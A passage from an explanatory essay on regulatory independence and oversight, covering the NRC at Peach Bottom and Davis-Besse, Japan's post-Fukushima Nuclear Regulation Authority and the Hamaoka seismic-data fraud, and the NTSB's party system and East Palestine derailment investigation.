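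The inspectors also found the night shift hard. Reactor operators said that one inspector had fallen asleep beside the Unit 3 controls early on 30 March, and the company, which was investigating its own staff, passed the claim on. The NRC's internal investigators interviewed the people on duty and checked computer records of who had entered and left the room, but did not substantiate the claim. The inspector had become very tired and had gone out to revive himself, as his instructions told him to. The records did show a gap of 27 minutes with no inspector in the control room, which the instructions also allowed. The NRC had to bring in inspectors from other plants to keep watch around the clock for one week.

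Peach Bottom stayed shut for two years. In 1988 the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and fined 33 present or former operators $500 to $1,000 each, the first civil penalties it had imposed on individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let the plant restart.

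The NRC reacted less strongly when people were again found asleep at Peach Bottom in 2007. This time they were security guards, and the agency let the plant keep running. In *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that it could see no reason for the difference. One possible reason is that guards protect the reactor from attack but do not operate it.

### Davis-Besse: the order that the NRC shelved

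In the last of the three cases, the NRC had months to consider its decision. Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had escaped an accident in 1977, belonged in 2001 to the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company. The lid of its reactor vessel, or vessel head, is a steel dome 18 feet across. Tubes called nozzles pass through it and carry the mechanisms that move the control rods. Inspectors had found cracks in nozzles at similar reactors. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could blow the nozzle out, and cooling water would pour through the hole.

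CBS News reported that 14 plants were due to inspect their nozzles in the autumn of 2001. The company running Davis-Besse wanted to wait because the inspection required a shutdown, and it had already planned one for refuelling at the end of March 2002. The NRC's staff prepared an order to shut the plant by 31 December 2001. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the company insisted that the plant could run safely until March, and the NRC shelved the order and accepted a shutdown date of 16 February 2002 instead.

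The plant shut down on the agreed date, and workers dealing with the cracked nozzles found a pineapple-sized cavity in the vessel head on 7 March, according to GAO (2004). Boric acid in cooling water that leaked through a cracked nozzle had eaten through about six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water, and it was never meant to carry the pressure. On 13 March the NRC issued a confirmatory action letter that required the plant to get its approval before restarting (NRC, 2002). Approval took two years. In 2003 the agency rated the damage Red, its most serious grade.

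The NRC's Inspector General, its internal auditor, reported on 30 December 2002 that the staff had allowed FirstEnergy to delay shutting down its Ohio plant largely because they were concerned about the cost to the company, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. He also thought that the NRC had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a danger before it would close a plant. It had applied a much lower standard at Peach Bottom, where the loss of reasonable assurance of safety was enough.

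NRC chairman Richard Meserve replied for all five commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He accepted one of the Inspector General's five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He said the decision allowed "a slight delay" while the agency looked into possible cracks. According to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002), the NRC said its staff had been weighing the risk from cracks, knew nothing of a hole, and would have shut the plant at once if they had known about it.

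The GAO criticised how the NRC made its decision more than its motives. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so the staff borrowed guidance for judging whether a plant could change the terms of its licence. They did not always follow it, and they kept poor records of how they applied it. They estimated that the added risk of core damage was above the level the agency generally accepts, and the GAO thought even this estimate was too low.

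The plant ran for 47 days beyond 31 December, about an eighth of a year, so the delay added only about an eighth of the risk that the cracks would add in a full year. That could make the delay look acceptable, but the calculation depended on the yearly figure, and the staff's figure could not include a hole that nobody had seen. The NRC had agreed to postpone the inspection that would have revealed it.

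Meserve is right that officials should be judged on what they could have known, but much of what the NRC thought it knew came from the company. In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that its employees had given the NRC false information about past inspections of the vessel head, and it agreed to pay $28 million. According to the GAO, the NRC's own resident inspectors also knew of boric acid deposits on the head and air monitors clogged with it. They did not realise how serious this could be and did not fully pass it on to colleagues, some of whom might have recognised the problem.

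If the Inspector General was right about the motive, the NRC lacked protection from those whom a halt would harm. It also lacked a test of its own, because it had not inspected the metal. The evidence for this second failing is stronger, and the failing does not depend on anyone's motives. Given the stakes, the NRC did not need proof to order a shutdown. The plant had to stop within three months anyway, so an order would only have brought that date forward, while a burst vessel head would have been a major accident.

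### What the NRC changed

After Three Mile Island, the NRC first worked to improve the flow of information. It installed a direct telephone line from every operating plant to headquarters, required plants to report significant events immediately, and staffed its operations centre around the clock. It added the live data feed later. The NRC also required instruments that show the water level in the core and whether the relief valve is open. It created an office to collect and study reports from operating plants, so that other plants would learn in time of a near-miss like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977, and later added more resident inspectors.

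The NRC also dealt with the confusion over who was in charge. President Carter's commission had wanted a single administrator to replace the five NRC commissioners. Carter kept the five commissioners but proposed stronger powers for their chairman, particularly in an emergency, and removed Hendrie as chairman. In 1980 the NRC made an adequate emergency plan a condition of any new operating licence. It also set the planning zone for direct exposure to radiation at about ten miles, up from the five miles that the counties around Three Mile Island had planned for.

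Plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and rate one another's plants, and the NRC cut back some of its own team inspections because the institute was doing similar ones. In 1985 the GAO asked the NRC to keep a list of all the institute's evaluations and to decide how far those evaluations justified fewer NRC inspections. The NRC did neither, and said that its inspectors could read the reports at the plants.

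The response to Peach Bottom was narrower. The NRC sent every plant a notice that restated its rules on alertness, such as a ban on games and on reading unrelated to the job, and imposed no new requirements. Papers filed with Stello's proposal also describe a 1987 policy that would limit resident inspectors to five years at one site. Several resident inspectors objected strongly to it when a commissioner met them that December. The papers do not link the limit to the sleeping operators, and the NRC later raised it to seven years.

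After the Davis-Besse incident, an NRC task force made 51 recommendations in September 2002, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In February 2003 the agency ordered the owners of similar reactors to inspect their vessel heads on a fixed schedule, so that no company could again negotiate the date of its first inspection. In 2004 the GAO still wanted specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, and it doubted that the NRC would fully address many of the causes of the incident. The NRC (2004) replied that the GAO's draft did not give a balanced account of the NRC's actions.

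## How did Japan rebuild its nuclear regulator after Fukushima?

Japan abolished and replaced its regulator, whereas the NRC remained the same agency and changed its procedures after each failure. The old regulator, NISA, was part of the economy ministry's agency for planning Japan's energy supply, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*. NISA also regulated explosives, high-pressure gas and mines. A separate body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), did much of the technical work, including plant inspections, safety analysis, research and emergency support for NISA. The Diet, Japan's parliament, voted to create JNES in 2002, after TEPCO was found to have falsified safety records. A third body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, double-checked NISA's work. Yet in March 2011 the government still depended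 on TEPCO for information about the Fukushima plant.

### A commission of five

The *Act on the Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority* (2012) replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with a single Nuclear Regulation Authority. Its chairman and four commissioners "exercise their authority independently". The prime minister appoints them for five years with the consent of both houses of the Diet. To dismiss one for incapacity or misconduct, the prime minister must hear the Authority's opinion and then get the consent of both houses. Members of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission probably lost comparable protection from dismissal in June 2026.

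The Authority sits within the Environment Ministry, which does not promote nuclear power. The Act bars anyone who works for a nuclear business from becoming a commissioner. Katsuta and Suzuki, in *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (2017), report that candidates must also tell the Diet about any donations they have received from nuclear companies, and that people who have worked for those companies in the past three years are ineligible. Under a "no-return rule", the Authority's employees may not transfer to a government office that promotes nuclear energy. Without the rule, staff who expected to return to the economy ministry would have had a reason not to offend it. The rule does not restrict where staff come from, and most of the Authority's first employees came from the bodies it replaced.

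After an accident, the Authority's staff can enter a site, question people, take samples and impound documents. The penalties are light, since a person who lies to these investigators risks a fine of at most 300,000 yen, or about $2,000.

The "back-fitting" rule that the Diet added to the reactor law in 2012 probably mattered more than any of this. It requires existing plants to meet the latest safety standards, whereas previously a plant that already had a licence did not have to meet later ones. The Authority's new standards took effect in July 2013, and Katsuta and Suzuki count 49 reactors that had to pass a review before they could run again. Because the reactors were already off, the companies had to justify starting them, whereas an American official who doubts a reactor's safety has to justify stopping it, as the NRC's staff found at Davis-Besse.

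### A limit on the prime minister

The politicians who negotiated the 2012 law disagreed about what Prime Minister Kan had done wrong the year before. The view that prevailed, according to Katsuta and Suzuki, was that he had intervened too much in the response and caused confusion. His defenders thought an elected leader had to be able to give orders, because Kan had gone to TEPCO's headquarters on 15 March 2011 to stop what he believed was a plan to abandon the plant.

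Kan's successor, Yoshihiko Noda, proposed a new agency under the environment minister and wanted the prime minister to keep the power to give orders in an emergency. The opposition Liberal Democratic Party and its ally Komeito wanted an independent commission and no political interference in technical decisions. Noda's party lacked a majority in the upper house, so it needed a deal. It accepted the commission, and the opposition agreed to let the prime minister keep a general power to give instructions, with one exception.

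Article 20 of Japan's nuclear emergency law lets the prime minister, as head of the emergency headquarters, instruct ministries, local governments and the plant's operator. These instructions may not cover judgments that the Nuclear Regulation Authority has to make purely on technical and specialist knowledge to keep nuclear facilities safe. This exception would not apply to evacuating a town or sending troops, but it would probably apply to deciding whether to vent a reactor.

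Under the Act, the commission normally needs its chairman and at least two other members to make a decision, but in an emergency the chairman can act alone if there is no time to meet. The chairman can then recognise a nuclear emergency, notify the prime minister and draft the instructions to local authorities, but must report to the other members at their next meeting.

Japan has not had to use the exception in a real emergency. It would have made little difference in March 2011, because NISA had no technical judgment of its own to protect. The new Authority needed specialists to form its own technical judgment.

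### Bringing the specialists inside

The Authority absorbed JNES in 2014. Many of JNES's 400 staff joined it, bringing its workforce close to 1,000, according to World Nuclear News' *More manpower for Japanese regulator*. The Authority expected the most experienced of them to mentor its existing staff. It had 17 applications to restart reactors at the time, and the speed of its reviews depended partly on its staffing.

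The merger addressed the reliance on outside experts that Gail Marcus had criticised in 2011. *Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority*, a political science paper based on interviews and documents, argues that in-house expertise and distance from the rest of the bureaucracy helped the Authority resist pressure from supporters of nuclear power. A study of one agency can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the new law or of public anger after the accident, but the explanation is plausible because a commission that can't assess a company's submission can hardly form an independent judgment of it.

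### Inspectors who can go where they want

The Authority invited the IAEA to review its work in January 2016. Claims Journal reported that the 17 reviewers found it independent and transparent but criticised its inspections. Japanese law prescribed inspectors' work in such detail that they could not move freely around a plant or respond quickly to a problem. Philippe Jamet, the French commissioner who led the team, said that "inspectors should be allowed to go where they want". Japan already stationed inspectors at its plants, including Fukushima Dai-ichi, where NISA's staff left the site early in the accident.

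An earlier IAEA mission had raised the same problem in 2007, four years before the accident, while also commending Japan for strengthening its legal framework. Countries decide for themselves whether to fix the defects that international reviewers identify, and Japan did nothing about this one.

This time the Authority began work before the final report arrived and had an action plan by 16 March 2016, according to its annual report. The Diet changed the law in 2017, and a new inspection system, based partly on the American model of resident inspection, started in April 2020. Inspectors can enter any part of a plant at any time, choose what to inspect according to risk, and grade their findings in four colours.

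The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its own risk models to judge how serious an inspection finding is. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority planned to use the plant operators' models instead, after checking whether they were sound, according to its fiscal 2022 report.

The IAEA visited again from 26 January to 6 February 2026 and sent its final report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) told other governments that the reviewers had observed "a highly independent regulator with clear leadership". The Japanese government chose this quotation, and the IAEA also made recommendations. But the praise is consistent with the 2016 review, and the Authority had by then refused two companies.

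### Two refusals

The Authority's first big test under the new inspection system involved TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa station, the world's largest by capacity. In September 2020 an employee there used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. TEPCO later reported that some of its intruder detectors were broken, and the Authority's inspectors found the company's substitute measures inadequate. An IAEA security team had visited the plant in 2018, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews nuclear security in Japan*.

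In March 2021 the Authority gave the failures its most serious grade, red. The following month it ordered TEPCO not to move nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented the company from loading and starting a reactor. The Authority lifted the ban in December 2023, after spending more than two years checking TEPCO's corrections. Unit 6 restarted in early 2026. In November TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor because of a construction problem, according to *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026).

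The evidence in the TEPCO case was fairly easy to obtain. An inspector can see whether a detector works, and the risk of an unauthorized person in a control room is clear without a model. The second refusal depended on geology. Japan prohibits reactors directly above active faults, and the Japan Atomic Power Company wanted to restart Tsuruga 2, a reactor on the Sea of Japan coast with a suspected active fault nearby.

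In February 2020 the Authority said the company had rewritten records of a drilling survey, mostly at points crucial to deciding whether the fault was active. Reviewers had earlier versions to compare with the new ones. The company said it had only updated the records to reflect a new method of observation. Toyoshi Fuketa, then the Authority's chairman, called this explanation "preposterous", according to Japan Today's *Watchdog halts Tsuruga nuclear safety assessment after data tampering* (2021). The Authority halted the review in August 2021, and in April 2023 the commissioners were still discussing how to proceed after the errors in the documents, according to their minutes (2023).

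When the review resumed, the Authority's experts rejected the company's claim that the fault was unlikely to be active. The Authority issued a draft refusal in August 2024 and took public comments for 30 days, according to Argus' *Japan's NRA rejects restart for Tsuruga No.2 reactor*. It confirmed the decision in November, disqualifying a reactor under the new standards for the first time, according to ABC News' *Japanese regulators disqualify a reactor under post-Fukushima safety standards*.

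The burden of proof was on the company, which failed to show that the fault would not move. A mistaken refusal would also have done less harm than at a working plant, since Tsuruga 2 had not run since 2011.

### Hamaoka: genuine numbers, dishonestly chosen

The Hamaoka plant is on the Pacific coast, in the area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric Power, shut it down in 2011 at the government's request and applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart units 3 and 4. The most important number in such an application is the strongest shaking that the plant must withstand. Engineers estimate it partly by simulating earthquakes on nearby faults, and their results vary because no one can predict in detail how a fault will break.

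Chubu told the Authority that it had run 20 random simulations for each case and chosen the one closest to their average as the representative wave. In *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, published by a group that campaigns against nuclear power, Kamisawa (2026) uses the company's own account to describe two ways it cheated. From about 2012, Chubu produced sets of 20 simulations until one gave a result it liked. From 2018, it also chose the wave it wanted first and then picked 19 others to put that wave near the average.

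The second method is hard to detect. Suppose that simulations of one earthquake give an average peak shaking of 1,000 gal (a unit of acceleration; gravity is about 980 gal), with a standard deviation of 150. The average of 20 random simulations has a standard error of 150/√20, or about 34, so it will fall between roughly 930 and 1,070 about 95% of the time. A company that wants 800 takes a simulation that gave 800 and adds 19 others that average 800. Every number is a real output of the model, and the chosen wave is the closest to the average of its set, so a regulator that checks only the set will find nothing wrong. If the regulator runs 20 random simulations itself, their average will be close to 1,000, because a random set has almost no chance of averaging 800, which is six standard errors lower.

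Chubu had a contractor select from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases nearly 30,000, Nuclear Engineering International reported in July 2026. In September 2023, the Authority broadly approved the company's figure for maximum shaking.

According to Kamisawa, Chubu adopted the second method after a meeting in May 2018 at which the Authority's reviewers asked the company to assume that earthquakes on a nearby fault could start at a depth of 5 kilometres instead of 8. This was a good technical question, but the reviewers accepted the company's answer without looking at the data behind it.

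The Authority learned of the data fraud from an outside tip-off in February 2025 and began questioning Chubu that May. The company then rewrote data in 69 of the 225 sets under investigation, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Chubu made the matter public on 5 January 2026. An inquiry by outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). There were too few records to judge the other 17.

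Senior managers dismissed concerns that people inside the company raised in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The inquiry also suggested that staff were motivated by pressure from their managers over delays to the restart. Chubu's president and chairman resigned, and in September the company withdrew its applications, so the Authority never had to refuse them. Press reports differ on whether the Authority had scrapped the review in January or only paused it. On 1 December, the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为"最严重"级别* (Zhang, 2026) cited Japanese reports that the Authority's staff had put the fraud at the most serious of four levels. Zhang expected a penalty before the end of the year.

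The reactors were off throughout, so the false data put nobody in immediate danger. But the case raises questions about the 2012 design, because Chubu deceived a regulator that had legal independence, about 1,000 staff and its own specialists about the most important number. The IAEA's reviewers arrived to assess that regulator three weeks after the news broke.

### Should a reviewer assume that the applicant might lie?

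The Authority's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said on 7 January that he did not plan to look for similar fraud at other companies, because reviews and inspections had found no sign of it. The environmental group FoE Japan (2026) replied in an urgent petition that these checks had found no sign of fraud at Hamaoka either. The anti-nuclear network WISE (2026) reported that by the end of the month the Authority had decided to send other operators a notice about preparing their applications properly.

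Several critics want the Authority to run its own calculations alongside the company's, which Japanese officials call cross-checking. Commissioner Sugiyama gave his personal objection in a speech at an industry conference, *JANSI Annual Conference 2026 挨拶* (2026). He called it unrealistic to conduct reviews on the assumption that an application might contain lies. His main concern was that a review depends on the regulator and the applicant recognising each other's competence and morals, and becomes difficult as soon as the regulator has the possibility of falsehood in mind. He was less concerned with cost or with whether reviewers could detect a lie. He accepted that the Authority had to do something, and hoped that companies would keep traceable records voluntarily.

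Sugiyama is right that engineers discuss uncertain science more frankly when they trust each other. But a regulator that relies on this trust cannot reach an independent technical judgment, because its conclusions depend on the applicant's honesty. If the Authority routinely rechecked a few calculations in every application, no company would have reason to feel accused or singled out.

The Authority would need to recheck only a few assessments. If a company had tampered with a fifth of its assessments, and recalculating a tampered one always exposed it, ten random rechecks would catch at least one about nine times in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89). Each recheck would take real work, since the Authority would have to build its own model of the fault. But safety analysis was one of JNES's legal functions, and the Authority has employed many former JNES staff since 2014.

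In the Diet on 24 November 2026, the Communist member Kotaro Tatsumi argued that cross-checking would also deter fraud. He said that the inquiry's report showed the company had feared a cross-check by the Authority more than anything else, and that such checks would have prevented some of the fraud. Yamanaka answered that the Authority would not cross-check, but was considering whether to make companies keep important data traceable. The Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, reported the exchange in *規制委が独自解析を* (2026). The newspaper is partisan on this issue, but Yamanaka's refusal is not in dispute.

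Traceable records would help, because a reviewer could ask to see all 1,000 simulations and not just the chosen 20. But they work only if somebody looks at them and the company has not altered them, and Chubu altered 69 sets after the questioning began. Tatsumi returned on 3 December to complain about the Authority's own record-keeping. According to Shimbun Akahata's *公文書をＡＩで改変* (2026), Authority staff had used AI to alter documents about Hamaoka that they supplied to him, and they apologised.

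### Too slow, or too close to the government?

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. By September 2026, 15 had restarted and 17 more were at some stage of review. The government's energy plan of February 2025 calls for the country to "make maximum use of nuclear power", so politicians and power companies complain about the pace. Some reviews had already lasted more than three and a half years by early 2017. Tomari 3, in Hokkaido, got its permit only in July 2025, and Sugiyama attributed the delay to assessments of earthquakes and other natural hazards.

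Slow reviews are expensive because each idle reactor means more imported fuel, but some of the delay is the companies' fault. Katsuta and Suzuki blame operators who aimed for the lowest level of safety that would pass, which led to repeated objections from the Authority. Katsuta sat on one of the Authority's advisory committees, so he is not a neutral source, but the Tsuruga and Hamaoka cases support his account. In both, the Authority spent years reviewing data that the companies had altered or cherry-picked. Hamaoka also suggests that slow reviews can themselves do harm, because staff there manipulated the data under schedule pressure.

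Other critics fear that the government will gradually weaken the Authority's independence. The 2012 law required a review after three years and raised the option of moving the Authority to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister. In 2015 its foreign advisers worried that it would lose its independence if it moved, The Japan Times reported. The move did not happen, and the current Act still places the Authority under the Environment Ministry. Katsuta and Suzuki saw subtler pressure in the Diet, where the chairman regularly had to explain why reactor restarts were taking so long.

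The dispute over old reactors shows how the Authority can lose influence without being overruled. After Fukushima, the Diet limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20. When the government wanted longer lives for reactors, Yamanaka said at an October press conference (2022) that the length of operation was a question of energy policy and the Authority was in no position to give an opinion on it. His argument has some logic, because a reactor's condition matters more than its age, and the Authority could still refuse to let a deteriorated reactor run. In February 2023 the commissioners approved new rules for ageing reactors by four votes to one. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari dissented, saying the change did not make reactors safer.

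The Diet then moved the time limit into a law that the economy ministry administers and let companies exclude years spent shut down for reviews, so some reactors can run for more than 60 years. Since June 2025 the Authority has had to approve management plans for every reactor over 30 years old, each covering at most ten years. It kept the technical decision about each reactor but gave up the simple limit that applied to all of them. To judge the condition of a 60-year-old reactor, the Authority needs a great deal of data from the company, which it did not need to apply an age limit.

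To speed up its work, the Authority is considering whether to review natural hazards separately from the plant's equipment. In June 2026 another Communist member of the Diet, Tomo Iwabuchi, accused it of streamlining reviews and loosening rules at the industry's request, and demanded that it stop, according to Shimbun Akahata's *原発規制緩和撤回を* (2026). Splitting the reviews need not weaken them if the Authority spends some of the time it saves checking the companies' numbers.

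## What can crash and chemical accident investigators do without the power to halt anything?

Japan's nuclear regulator could keep Tsuruga 2 switched off because the company needed the regulator's permission to run the reactor. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the US Chemical Safety Board have no such power, so after an accident they have to persuade the companies and regulators whose mistakes they describe to make changes.

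### Why Congress separated investigation from regulation

When Congress brought the federal transport agencies into one Department of Transportation in 1967, it put the NTSB inside the department, alongside the FAA. Investigators then worked for a department whose mistakes they might have to expose, since a crash can result from an FAA air traffic controller's error or a flawed design that FAA engineers approved. Congress moved the board out of the department through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that an investigating agency had to be "totally separate and independent from any other", according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*.

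A regulator that investigates accidents in its own industry also tends to look for a broken rule, because it can punish the person who broke it. It may overlook a rule that its own staff wrote badly or failed to write.

The 1974 act also gave the board some protection for its budget. The NTSB would submit its budget and legislative proposals to Congress and the administration at the same time, according to a White House memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. The president's budget office can still propose less, but Congress knows what the board asked for. The president appoints the five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may come from one party, and at least three must have technical qualifications or professional standing in transport safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation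 Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007).

### From the wreckage to a recommendation

The NTSB keeps a "Go Team" of specialists on rotation, and those on duty must be reachable 24 hours a day. A senior investigator leads the team, and each specialist investigates one part of the accident. At an air crash, the structures specialist documents the wreckage and calculates the angle at which the aircraft hit the ground. Others study the engines, the weather, the air traffic control recordings, or the crew's duties, health and training in the days before. The team stays at the scene for a few days to several weeks, and some members then go on to places such as an engine maker's plant or an airline's training base.

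Much of the board's independent knowledge comes from its own laboratories in Washington, where staff read flight recorders and examine broken parts. A metal part that cracked slowly over thousands of flights usually has fine parallel marks on the broken surface, and a part that snapped in the crash does not. A metallurgist with a microscope can therefore tell whether a break helped cause the crash or resulted from it without asking the manufacturer. But the metallurgist still needs the manufacturer's figures for the loads the part should have carried to judge whether it was strong enough.

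An NTSB investigation normally takes 12 to 24 months, according to the agency's *The Investigative Process*. The board can warn people sooner by issuing an urgent recommendation long before it determines the cause. The team at the scene meets at the end of each day and can consider whether the evidence already justifies one.

The board's recommendations bind nobody, but the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of a recommendation. The Secretary must give a timetable for anything the department accepts and reasons for anything it refuses, and the board publishes the exchange. Each year the Secretary must also report to Congress on the airline recommendations that the department has refused or not yet finished carrying out, and explain any missed deadlines. The Code puts no such duty on railways,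 manufacturers, state governments or the Army.

By August 2024 the NTSB had issued more than 15,500 recommendations and closed about 12,700 of them. Recipients had carried out 82% of the closed ones, or about two-thirds of all those issued, though they may still act on some of the others. These figures don't measure how much recipients would have done anyway, or how long they took. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA flight 800 in 1996, killing 230 people, the NTSB asked for measures against flammable vapour in tanks, but the FAA didn't issue its main rule on the subject until 2008.

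Regulators sometimes have a good reason to refuse an investigator's recommendation. The NTSB wanted airlines to put children under two in their own safety seats. The FAA objected that parents would have to buy another ticket and that some families would drive instead, which is arguably more dangerous than flying. Investigators focus on deaths in crashes, but regulators also have to consider deaths that a new rule could cause elsewhere. If one agency did both jobs, it would probably settle such disagreements internally, and the public would see only the decision.

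The board has tried to get more of its recommendations accepted by working with the department's agencies while drafting them. Critics told Congress's researchers that this could lead it to avoid requests that a regulator would find difficult. The board depends on its reputation for saying what it found, and softening a recommendation to get the FAA to accept it may weaken that reputation.

### Help from the firms under investigation

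The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year. It manages this through the party system, inviting organisations involved in an accident to supply experts. The parties to an air crash inquiry usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' and flight attendants' unions. The FAA takes part automatically, and the NTSB chooses the other parties. The NTSB also takes part in foreign inquiries into accidents involving US-made aircraft, including the two 737 MAX crashes.

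The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which each party's experts must sign, sets the conditions for taking part. The experts must have technical knowledge that the investigation needs, and they may not withhold anything relevant. Lawyers, insurers and claimants' representatives are excluded. The experts work in groups led by NTSB investigators. Everyone in a group signs its field notes, and anyone who objects to a passage writes the objection beside it. The experts need the lead investigator's permission to pass information to colleagues at their own company who are outside the inquiry.

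The parties then check the factual reports for accuracy, but NTSB staff alone analyse the facts and write the final report, because this is where the parties' influence could do most harm. A party may submit its own proposed findings, which go into the public file, but may not speak with the board's members during the public meeting at which they vote, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*.

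An obvious objection to the system is that victims' families will often sue these same companies. Salon (1999) reported both sides of the argument while RAND, a research organisation, was studying the system at the request of Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman. Defenders said that every participant had a conflict of interest, and that this produced balanced findings. An engine maker has good reason to point out the airline's poor maintenance, and the airline has good reason to point out a weak engine. Critics said that the NTSB did not press companies hard enough for information that could incriminate them.

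The defenders' argument works only if some other party knows about the problem and gains by revealing it. Other parties may neither know about a manufacturer's internal test results nor gain by revealing them. The rule against withholding information helps only when an investigator knows enough to notice that something is missing.

RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party system worked well in most circumstances, but that its inherent conflicts of interest could damage an investigation or make it look compromised. The researchers were at least as worried about the NTSB itself, which lacked training, equipment and facilities and controlled its information poorly. Flight International reported that the study found the agency "stretched to the limit", and "insular" because it made too little use of experts in universities and other government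 agencies. An agency with few experts of its own needs the parties more and is less able to check what they tell it.

Some experts have wanted the NTSB to rely more on government laboratories and universities. The board almost never admits outside consultants to its working groups, saying that it invites parties for their knowledge of their own products. A metallurgy professor can explain why a bolt broke, for example, but only the manufacturer knows how many bolts from the same batch are still in use on aircraft. The board also argues that a company that takes part can start fixing the problem at once. These arguments support involving companies in gathering facts more than in judging them, which may be why the board reserves the analysis for its own staff.

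The board can expel a party that breaks the rules. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published information about the investigation. The board could still subpoena Tesla's documents, but it lost the company's voluntary cooperation.

### East Palestine: the wrong advice at the right moment

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in the small town of East Palestine, Ohio, after an overheated wheel bearing failed. Thirty-eight cars left the track, including eleven tank cars of hazardous materials. Three of these broke open, and their contents caught fire and heated five other cars carrying vinyl chloride, the raw material for PVC plastic.

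Vinyl chloride molecules can link into long chains in a reaction called polymerisation, which gives off heat. In a closed tank the heat speeds up the reaction, and the rising pressure can burst the tank. Norfolk Southern and its contractors feared that polymerisation had begun. They recommended a "vent and burn", in which a crew cuts holes in the tanks with explosives, lets the liquid run into a trench and sets it alight. The Federal Railroad Administration regards the method as a last resort for a tank that is about to fail.

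The decision belonged to the incident commander, local fire chief Keith Drabick. He approved the burn on 6 February, and a black mushroom cloud rose over the town. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate committee in March 2024 that he had 13 minutes to decide.

Oxy Vinyls, which made the chemical, told Norfolk Southern that no such reaction was taking place, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB identifies key safety issues in Norfolk Southern's Ohio derailment* (2024). Drabick said that nobody passed this on to him. The railway and its contractors also withheld accurate information from Oxy Vinyls' experts, according to NTSB investigators quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024).

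The tanks' temperature offered a way to choose between the two companies without trusting either, because runaway polymerisation heats a tank. The available evidence showed that the tank cars were cooling, yet the contractors kept recommending the burn. Outside readings can miss a hot spot inside a tank, so the falling temperatures did not prove that the tanks were safe, but they were a good reason to keep measuring for a few more hours.

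The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) announced on 25 June the board's conclusion that the burn had not been necessary to prevent a tank from failing, and that the commander had acted on "incomplete and misleading information" from Norfolk Southern's officials and contractors. The company had rejected three other ways of removing the chemical and begun planning the burn soon after the derailment.

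Norfolk Southern defended the decision, saying it had relied on the malfunction of the tanks' pressure relief devices as well as on temperatures. It added that nothing had kept Oxy Vinyls from joining the discussions, according to PBS's *Norfolk Southern botched call to blow open vinyl chloride tanks* (2024). This may be a fair defense of the railway, but the fire chief could not ask for Oxy Vinyls' opinion because he did not know it existed.

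Even the investigators struggled to get the temperatures. A contractor said it had neither taken nor kept such records. The NTSB suspected otherwise and found them through an employee's text messages, which took about two months to arrive, Homendy said in ABC News' *NTSB chair says Norfolk Southern interfered with derailment probe* (2024). She called the railway's abuse of the investigation "unprecedented and reprehensible". The NTSB faced this delay even with subpoena power and no deadline, while Drabick had needed the temperatures within minutes.

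Drabick's choice was reasonable given what he heard. If a tank might explode in the middle of a town, even a fairly small chance justifies burning the contents. But he overestimated that chance because he relied on the railway. People usually fear that a firm will play down a danger, but here the firm's side exaggerated it, and a regulator that guards only against false reassurance would not have caught the error. Some critics suspected that the railway wanted its line open again, though the NTSB's finding does not depend on that motive.

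NTSB investigators had been in East Palestine since the day after the derailment, but their job was to explain the accident while others ran the emergency response. Their conclusions came more than sixteen months after the burn, too late to help the people who had to decide on 6 February whether to do it. They could still help future fire chiefs. The board asked thirteen bodies for changes that included better training for volunteer firefighters, warning placards that survive a fire, and quicker sharing of information with incident commanders. In its letter to the Secretary of Transportation, the board asked for a response within 90 days (NTSB, 2024).

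### The Potomac: a danger that was still there

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying a published route that passed beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways.

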